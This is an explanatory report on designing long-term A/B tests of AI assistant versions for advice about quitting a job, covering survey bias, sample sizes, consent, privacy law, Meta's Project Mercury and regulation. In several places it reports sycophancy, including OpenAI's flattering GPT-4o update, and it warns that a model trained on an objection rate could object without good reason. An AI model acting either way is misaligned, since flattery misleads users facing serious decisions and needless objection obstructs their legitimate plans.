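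*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that long studies specify what would count as an adverse change, record people's starting point and assess them repeatedly. It also suggests measuring whether people considered real alternatives and could decline the advice. With this measure, researchers wouldn't have to decide who should have quit their job. But a version that challenges people's plans will almost inevitably make them consider alternatives, so it would score well even if nobody's working life improved.

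### Finding out what happened

The simplest method is for the company to send every eligible user a short survey about their work six months after the first message. A survey can cover things no database contains, such as whether somebody regrets leaving a job. It can also reach people who have stopped using the assistant, if the company sends it by email.

Anthropic has made a similar proposal to follow up with people after Claude has given them guidance, using Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that conducts research interviews. The proposal does not mention comparing model versions, but some of the tools for doing so exist. Anthropic says it may combine people's interview answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may analyze repeated interviews with the same person to see how their views change.

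*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally prompted chatbot with two versions designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial ran in the Google Health App and was offered to 5,960 American adults. Users of the specialized versions more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again, but the survey came immediately after the conversation. A second survey after the appointment could have shown whether users had raised the questions they prepared.

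The assistant version can distort survey results by affecting who answers and what they say. People who grew fond of a flattering assistant may be more willing to answer its maker's survey. Someone the assistant praised for having the courage to resign may also describe the same six months more favorably than someone it warned. Asking whether the assistant helped would be a poor way to compare these arms, given how helpful people found the flattering version in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

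Answers to factual questions are harder to distort. Gratitude is less likely to affect a user's answer to "How many weeks have you been without pay?" than to "Was the advice good?" In his surveys, Levitt reminded people which decision they had faced but not how the coin had landed. A company could likewise mention the topic without repeating the advice.

Users' answers may also depend on who asks. Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* repeated the experiment and found no such effect. People may still be polite to an assistant they have told about their troubles, so a plain form that is identical in both arms is safer than a question from the assistant.

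A friend's answers can partly check a user's own. The friend has not talked to the assistant, but may repeat what the user has said. About 30% of Levitt's coin flippers named a friend or relative whom he could also survey. Among these flippers, the additional surveys raised the share with at least one response from 77% to 84%. Levitt asked the friends and relatives only about the flipper's general happiness, and later regretted not asking about the decision.

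A company could instead look for outcomes in later conversations. Users write things like "I handed in my notice" or "I've been out of work for three months", and a language model can search for such remarks without interrupting anyone. But, as with LinkedIn profiles, the assistant version can influence which users report an outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people in each arm quit, and in each arm half do well and half do badly. In the flattering arm, 40% of those who do well mention their outcome later, compared with 10% of those who do badly. In the challenging arm, 20% of both groups mention it. The company would find 200 good results and 50 bad ones in the flattering arm, a success rate of 80%, and 100 of each in the challenging arm, a success rate of 50%. The 30-point gap would come entirely from differences in who mentioned their outcome.

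Automated reading adds its own errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a language model to sort the message that follows each answer in real chats into four categories. One person then checked a sample of messages the model had placed in these categories. A check like this can reveal false positives but not the cases the model missed, and with only one checker it can't show whether people would agree on the labels. A company using a model to find job outcomes in conversations would also need to check conversations in which the model found none.

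Anthropic encountered related problems when it let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each through an automated tool. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying chats. Some questions that worked well on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. One of the groups, METR, checked the tool by comparing Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with known completion times. A company could similarly check what the software infers about job outcomes from chats against survey answers from a sample of the same users.

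Some results never appear in a chat. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system in which people record how their use of language models turned out. In one case, the conversation looked productive and the user rated it positively, but only the user's later note revealed a failure.

Connected apps are a third source. If a user has linked their calendar, email or bank account, the company might see an interview, a job offer or a missing salary payment, each with a date. The user doesn't have to remember or report anything. But people who link such accounts are unusual, and users may be more likely to link them if they are given a version they trust more. The company should therefore count only accounts that people linked before they entered the test.

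An app's data can still depend on the assistant version if people have to enter it themselves. In their trial of a nutrition chatbot, Li and colleagues took food diaries from the app MyFitnessPal, and the chatbot reminded people who had forgotten to log a meal. If one version gave more effective reminders, its users would appear to eat more even if they didn't. The researchers also temporarily lost access to the app's data for reasons outside their control. Records of salary payments wouldn't have gaps from forgotten entries, but researchers could still lose access to them.

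The fourth source is official records, such as tax or employment data, for people who agree to their use. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) took this approach in healthcare. Researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and took the results from medical records. These covered 5,838 completed visits by patients with access and 5,828 by patients of the same physicians who had no access. A third group covered 6,010 visits to physicians whose patients all lacked access, so the researchers could check whether physicians who saw chatbot users also began to treat their other patients differently.

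Tax records cover people who have stopped using the assistant or would never answer a survey, and a version can't bias them by being likable. It can only affect who consents to the use of their records, and the company can prevent that by asking for consent before the test begins. But judged by these records, someone who leaves a well-paid job they hate for a lower-paid one they enjoy would appear worse off.

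Surveys and records work best together. Suppose users in the flattering arm report better results in the survey, but employment records for a random sample of both arms show no difference in work or pay. The company should then suspect that the version mainly changed how people describe their lives, though the survey difference might reflect real satisfaction.

### Comparing everyone as assigned

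The company should compare all eligible users in one arm with all eligible users in the other, including those who ignored the advice, closed the chat after one message or left for a competitor. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. Comparing only the people who followed the advice would undo the randomization, because the assistant version affects who follows the advice.

Surveys make this difficult because the company doesn't have results for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16% of the people in their chatbot arms, and dropout didn't differ significantly between versions. They estimated the missing results by assuming that people who dropped out were like those who stayed, after accounting for the information they had about them. That assumption is modest when 84% of people finish, but if only 10% answer, the estimates depend mostly on it.

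A very small imbalance can then produce a false result. Suppose half of the users in each arm succeed. In the flattering arm, 10.05% of those who succeeded answer the survey, compared with 9.95% of those who failed. In the challenging arm, the rates are reversed. Both arms have a 10% response rate, so the usual check would not reveal the problem. But the survey shows a success rate of 50.25% in the flattering arm and 49.75% in the challenging one. A test designed to detect a half-point difference would probably show, wrongly, that flattery improves outcomes.

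The best remedy for bias from missing answers is a higher response rate. By offering extra podcast material, Levitt got two-month answers for 1,362 of the 2,186 coin tosses about quitting a job (62%). Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of participants for two to three weeks. People in both studies had signed up for research, and ordinary users of an assistant would be harder to persuade to respond. But a company could pick a random sample of those who didn't answer, offer them money and remind them several times. If the results for this sample differ from those of the original respondents in one arm of the test but not the other, the original comparison is biased.

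### How many users it takes

An illustration shows how large such a test would have to be. Suppose 5% of users have an eligible conversation and 10% of those answer the survey. About half of people succeed. The two versions give materially different advice in 10% of eligible cases, and in those cases the better advice raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The average effect on eligible users is then

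0.10 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 0.05 threshold, when the success rate is p, each arm needs about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

answers. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.005, that is about 157,000. Only one user in 200 is both eligible and willing to answer (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so each arm needs about 31 million users.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

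| Assumptions | Average effect | Answers per arm | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 31 million |
| 50% of people answer | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 6.3 million |
| Advice differs in 50% of cases | 2.5 points | 6,300 | 1.3 million |
| Both of these changes | 2.5 points | 6,300 | 250,000 |
| Only 0.5% of users are eligible | 0.5 points | 157,000 | 314 million |
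| Advice differs in 4.5% of cases | 0.225 points | 775,000 | 155 million |

Raising the survey response rate fivefold cuts the number of users a test needs to a fifth, while making the versions differ five times as often cuts it to a twenty-fifth, because the sample size formula squares the effect. A company therefore gains more from making the versions differ more often than from improving its surveys, although better surveys also reduce bias.

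The last two rows are probably closer to an ordinary comparison of model versions. In Anthropic's sample, which had one conversation per user, about 1.5% of conversations were about careers, and only some of those would have been about quitting. The share of eligible users grows if the company keeps enrolling people for a year. It also grows if the company includes other risky plans, but then the company needs an outcome that suits all of them. Anthropic also found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations. If a new version halved that rate and changed nothing else, the advice would differ in about 4.5% of those conversations.

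Even a gain of 5 points may be optimistic. Among Levitt's coin flippers with important decisions, those instructed to make a change were 11 points more likely to have made one two months later. If different advice had the same influence and worked only by changing whether people quit, each changed decision would have to raise the chance of success by 45 points to produce an average gain of 5. Advice can also help in other ways, such as by persuading someone who will resign anyway to find a new job first. But if the gain were only 2.5 points, the test would need four times as many users.

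The company needs far fewer users if it studies only conversations in which the versions disagree. When an eligible message arrives, it generates a response from each version and has a classifier judge whether they differ materially. It then randomly chooses which response the user sees. Because the company selects cases before this random choice, the selection can't depend on the arm. In the starting example, this leaves a tenth of the eligible users but an effect of 5 points among them. Each arm then needs about 1,570 answers, or 3.1 million users instead of 31 million. However, this method leaves out conversations in which the two versions start out alike and diverge later.

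A large company could also afford to pay for answers. At $10 each, 157,000 answers per arm would cost about $3.1 million in total.

### When the version changes first

By the time the surveys come back after six months, the company may have replaced both versions. Tribbia notes that many companies are unwilling to keep users on an old version.

But the company doesn't have to keep running both versions for as long as it follows the users. In Levitt's experiment, the coin influenced only decisions that people made in the first two months. An assistant's early advice may work similarly, so the company could keep the groups on separate versions for two months, move everyone to the same new version and compare the original groups at six months. This would measure the effect of two months with one style of advice. The medical trial in *Directional AI Advice* followed this pattern. Patients had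 chatbot access in June and early July 2025, and the researchers examined their records for October to December.

This produces a valid result about a version that no longer exists, which is of little help to a company deciding what to launch next. The company would learn more by randomizing a behavior instead of a version. Suppose it releases four models in a year. For each one, half of eligible users get the usual behavior and half get the model instructed to challenge plans, and people keep their assignment when the model changes. The company calculates the difference between the arms for each model and averages the four differences. Each model needs only about 39,000 of the 157,000 answers per arm.

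This design would also separate the effect of the behavior from the effects of other changes in an update, because the two arms of each model would differ only in how readily the assistant challenges people. Anthropic found less sycophancy in its newer models, but could not say how much its new training data had contributed because many other things had changed too.

The same instruction may have different effects on different models. A newer model might raise objections without being told to, or take the instruction too far. The company could adjust the wording for each model until the assistant raises a serious objection in, say, 30% of eligible conversations in one arm and 60% in the other.

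Kirk and colleagues used a more precise control in their trial of friendlier chatbots. They set the strength of the added pattern between −1 and +1, where zero left the model unchanged. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher settings made the model steadily friendlier without making it less coherent. Kirk and colleagues consider this control more reliable than a prompt and harder for users to override with their own instructions. They also rated 100 released models on the same scale, and the typical model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. A company could use such a scale to make sure "more challenging" means the same thing from one model to the next.

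Their results are also a reason to test more than two levels of challenge. People found moderately friendly versions the most appealing and were put off by friendlier ones. Challenge might work the same way, since people might consider one good objection but stop listening after five. A test that compared only the mildest and harshest versions could find no difference and miss a better version in between.

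A company can study several behaviors on the same users. Luettgau and colleagues independently varied three features of GPT-4o: safety instructions, how actionable its advice was, and whether it had personal details. This produced eight combinations. Half of the people who received advice had each feature, so the researchers could estimate its effect using everyone who received advice. A test about quitting a job could likewise vary whether the assistant challenges the plan and whether it asks about savings first.

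Randomizing a behavior shows whether that behavior is good for people, though not whether a new model is better overall. Any model might have the behavior, so the company can then measure it offline in each candidate. The rate of serious objections would become a proxy metric, and as with other proxies, a model trained on it might learn to object without good reason.

### Other advisers and uneven effects

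Few people decide to leave a job based only on an assistant's advice. In 22% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, professionals or websites. Some users will also ask a rival assistant the same question. If a quarter of users decide based on someone else's advice, the average effect falls by a quarter and the test needs about 78% more users to detect it.

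The company should ask in the survey whether users consulted other advisers, but keep those who did in the comparison. Somebody who dislikes being challenged may look for an assistant that agrees with them, so the version being tested can itself lead users to consult a rival. If the company dropped everyone who did so, it would remove the most irritated users from the group given the more challenging assistant and make that version look better than it was.

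An average can also hide opposite effects. A gain of 0.5 points could mean that 90% of people gained 1 point and the other 10% lost 4. Those who lost points might be people who wanted to get away from a bullying manager, but the assistant persuaded them to stay a few more months. The company can look for such effects if it decides in advance which groups to examine and identifies them from people's first messages, before the assistant version has affected anything. But the estimate for each group will be less certain than the overall average because it is based on fewer people.

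A test needs to count serious harms separately. Luettgau and colleagues counted how many people crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, between the conversation and the follow-up. About 6–8% did in each condition, with no sign of a difference between conditions. In a test about quitting, the equivalent might be the share of people who can no longer pay their rent.

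A test large enough to detect a change in the average outcome may be too small to detect a change in a rare one. Suppose 1% of people in the control arm fall behind on rent. With 157,000 survey answers per arm, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. With 6,300 per arm, which is enough for a sharper contrast between versions, the rate would have to rise to nearly 1.6% for the same chance of detection. People who have lost their home or their health may also be the least likely to answer a survey from the company whose assistant advised them. Records would therefore be far more useful than survey answers for measuring these outcomes.

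## Consent, privacy and who gains from measuring outcomes

People who ask an assistant whether to quit their job have not volunteered for research. A company could learn a lot by randomly varying the advice and then looking up their tax records, but it would risk the kind of outrage Facebook faced in 2014 over its experiment on users' emotions.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of randomly chosen users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors from Cornell University, describes the experiment, which involved 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, another saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

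People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words (down 0.1 percentage points) and slightly more negative ones (up 0.04 points). Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had given no consent beyond accepting Facebook's standard terms, and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Kramer and his co-authors had argued that users gave informed consent because everyone who opens an account agrees to Facebook's Data Use Policy.

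An institutional review board (IRB) normally checks research on people at US universities. Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on such research. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

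In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) uses the term "IRB laundering" for the broader problem of a university avoiding review by leaving enough of the work to a company that doesn't need one. Grimmelmann and another law professor also alleged that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had also run experiments, broke federal and Maryland law. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*.

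Some ethicists defended the study. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its ethicist Alex London thought Facebook didn't need explicit consent, though asking for it would have been better. In the title of a Nature article, London and his co-authors also warned that misjudgments would "drive social trials underground".

Facebook's technology chief conceded in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and had more senior people review the study. Facebook set up an internal panel to review research on sensitive subjects such as emotions. The panel had policy and public relations staff but no outside expert, according to Financial Advisor's *If You’re a Facebook User, You’re a Research Subject*. Non-experimental methods might have caused less anger, but they would have produced weaker evidence, as Allcott and colleagues found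 when they tried such methods.

### Objecting to the test but not to the launch

A company that doesn't know which of two versions gives better advice can launch one to everybody, or give each to half of its users and compare the results. With the launch, more people are exposed to a possible mistake and the company learns less. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) therefore considers it a moral error, the "A/B illusion", to be more suspicious of the test than of the untested launch. For example, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached a small number of users in its A/B test and everyone on the default model after its launch.

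*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) examined this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. One group of participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, a second that the director had a poster hung in every treatment room, and a third that the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern in a later study.

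Meyer and colleagues also analyzed the explanations people gave in four experiments. Of those who read about a randomized test, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made this complaint, although those scenarios didn't mention consent either.

A simpler explanation is that people object to a test because it includes an option they dislike. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that Meyer and colleagues analyzed their data incorrectly. After they corrected this, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked a corporate experiment no more than the worst option it tested.

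The published objection rates for scenarios outside hospitals leave room for this explanation:

| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | Sum | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
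| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

If nobody objects to both A and B, dislike of one option or the other could account for practically all of the objections to the test. Some people probably object to both, so it would account for fewer. This explanation also works poorly for another scenario, in which a doctor compares two approved blood pressure drugs called only "drug A" and "drug B". Participants had no reason to prefer either drug, yet they still rated the test as much less appropriate.

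Later research has not settled how general the effect is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, disputes that it generalizes, citing one exact replication and six modified ones. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact replication reproduced the effect, and that the others changed too many things at once to show why their results differed. Meyer and colleagues' scenarios didn't include chatbots, so a company can't use them to predict how its own users would react. The possibility of a backlash may still make it cautious, and Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect objections may skip a test or run it in secret.

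### Why following people up is more intrusive

Meyer's argument applies when nobody knows that one of the options is worse. It would support comparing an assistant's current behavior with a version that challenges risky plans more often, because people in the control group get what they would have got anyway. It would do little to justify testing a more flattering version, given the evidence that flattery makes people less willing to repair their relationships.

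The argument also covers only which version people get, not what the company learns about them afterwards. A company can launch a version without knowing anyone's salary, and it can count visits using records it already has. Following users' health or finances means collecting new information that could seriously harm them if it leaked. If the company searches later chats for outcomes, it will also read about partners and relatives who never consented.

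This suggests that a company could assign people to ordinary versions as it does now, but ask for explicit permission before linking their outside records. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends a similar distinction in health research. It considers most A/B tests minimal risk, but prefers informed consent for sensitive topics, or an explanation afterwards if telling people in advance would distort the result.

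Asking for consent may not make a survey much smaller. In the earlier example, only 10% of eligible users answered. If 20% agreed to take part and half of those answered, the company would get just as many responses. Consent matters far more for official records, which could otherwise cover nearly everyone. With records for all eligible users, that test would need about 3 million users per arm. If only 1% of eligible users agreed to share their records, the test would need about 314 million users per arm. A rate that low is possible, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to its deactivation study completed it.

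### What OpenAI's policies and EU law allow

A European user forms a contract with OpenAI by accepting its terms or just by using its services, according to OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026) both list improving its services and conducting research among its uses of personal data. The data include chats, survey answers and information from services that users connect. This wording is broad enough to cover an ordinary A/B test and probably a follow-up survey.

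Other parts of the policies would complicate a long study. Users can delete their chats, which OpenAI then normally removes within 30 days. If people deleted more chats under one version than under another, a comparison based on later chats would be biased. OpenAI also promises not to reidentify data it has de-identified, unless the law requires it, so it would have to link a user's version to an employment record before removing the user's name. In the US policy, OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. That might rule out searching chats for signs that someone has recovered from depression.

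Both policies let OpenAI receive information from advertisers, including what people buy from them. OpenAI therefore already has a way to learn about one kind of later outcome, purchases, and advertisers have a reason to share that data, since they want to know whether their ads work. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to tell OpenAI whether a tenant won a dispute.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. One is consent, and another is the company's "legitimate interests", provided the user's interests don't outweigh them. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, as OpenAI's European policy states. A company would have to record these objections separately for each test group, in case one version prompted more of them.

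The regulation is stricter about health data, which Article 9 prohibits using except on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. Salaries and debts are not among the article's special categories, so a company could track someone's career more easily than their illness. The difference is smaller in practice, because people who want to leave a job often mention burnout or anxiety, which can count as health data.

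The regulation also allows organizations to reuse data for scientific research, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A company would have a stronger claim to this exception for a study it intended to publish than for a private comparison of two versions. The exception would not oblige a hospital or tax authority to hand over its records.

### Why a company might want the results, or not

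A company could win customers with good evidence that its assistant improves people's lives. The incentive to collect that evidence is probably strongest when the buyer cares about a measurable result. A school wants better exam scores and an employer wants working code, but an individual who pays for help with a job search may cancel once they find work. OpenAI has published favorable exam results for study mode, which could help it sell to schools.

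Outcome data could also protect a company in court. A company that measured a version's effects and withdrew it when people got worse could argue that it had taken reasonable care. But if it launched the version despite those results, the data would help the people suing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

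Better outcomes may also mean less use. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all staff, and the memo that came with it set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of 2025. Four employees said that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. If a change that helped people reduced the number of daily users by 1%, OpenAI would need a gain of about 6% from everything else to reach the target, so a team might reasonably prefer not to look for such a change.

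The target doesn't show that OpenAI rejected any particular safety improvement. The company has also published unwelcome findings. Its trial with MIT, for example, linked heavy ChatGPT use to loneliness. But that trial did not test a planned launch, and its result did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw a successful version.

### Project Mercury

Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described what happened to a study of this kind at Meta, a project named Mercury. Lawyers for US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained internal documents about it. The project began in late 2019 and was meant to explore how Meta's apps affected well-being, polarization, news consumption and daily social life, according to Newsio's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025).

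Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Court filings allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staff member privately insisted the findings were valid. The lawsuit also accuses Meta of never disclosing the results and of lying to Congress about what it knew, according to Legal Reader.

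Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. The objection is plausible, because people know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. But Meta could have run a better study. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which Meta helped to run, also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. That makes it more likely that Mercury's result was at least in the right direction.

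A test of two assistant versions would be less open to Meta's objection, because users needn't know which version they have. But a company could cancel it just as easily. The public knows about Mercury only because of a lawsuit, through documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. The study by Allcott and colleagues involved academic researchers and was published. Two cases can't prove that outside researchers made the difference, but a company that wanted others to trust its results could give outsiders the right, before anyone knew the results, to publish them.

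A company's lawyers might draw another lesson from Mercury, which is never to start such a study.

### What regulators have asked for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they measure, test and monitor possible harm, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to respond. The order defines AI companions broadly enough to include a general assistant, since it covers chatbots that offer emotional support or social, educational or professional advice.

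Besides safety policies, the order requires companies to provide all research on whether a product causes harm or affects how often and how long people chat, and it defines research to include A/B tests. For each study, a company must give the dates, methods, findings and number of participants. For each significant update, it must also explain which measures and thresholds it used to assess possible harm before release, and give the job title of whoever approved the launch. An A/B test in which a new version made conversations longer would clearly qualify.

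The public will see much less than the FTC. The FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without names, so a published study might not reveal which company found what. The order also focuses on harm and engagement, so it might not uncover a test in which one version helped more people find jobs. The state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 could obtain some similar evidence.

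In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025, and they list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. Of the measures described here, this comes closest to giving outsiders the results themselves.

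The data-access rule in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lawmakers wrote the act with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. An assistant with a web search feature fits most easily as a search engine, but access to data about searches might not extend to conversations about quitting a job. A company can also ask for changes to a data request that would expose trade secrets.

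Both the FTC order and the EU rules depend on research a company has already done or data it already holds. Neither requires the company to find out how users fare six months later. They may even discourage it, because a company that never measures an outcome has no results on it to hand over.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. As enacted, the law also requires them to report annually, from July 2027, on these procedures and on how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

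These reports won't include A/B test results. But companies have to count the referrals, so they can't avoid disclosure by not measuring. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in crisis or if the chatbot became better at recognizing them. It also won't show whether anyone who received a referral got help.
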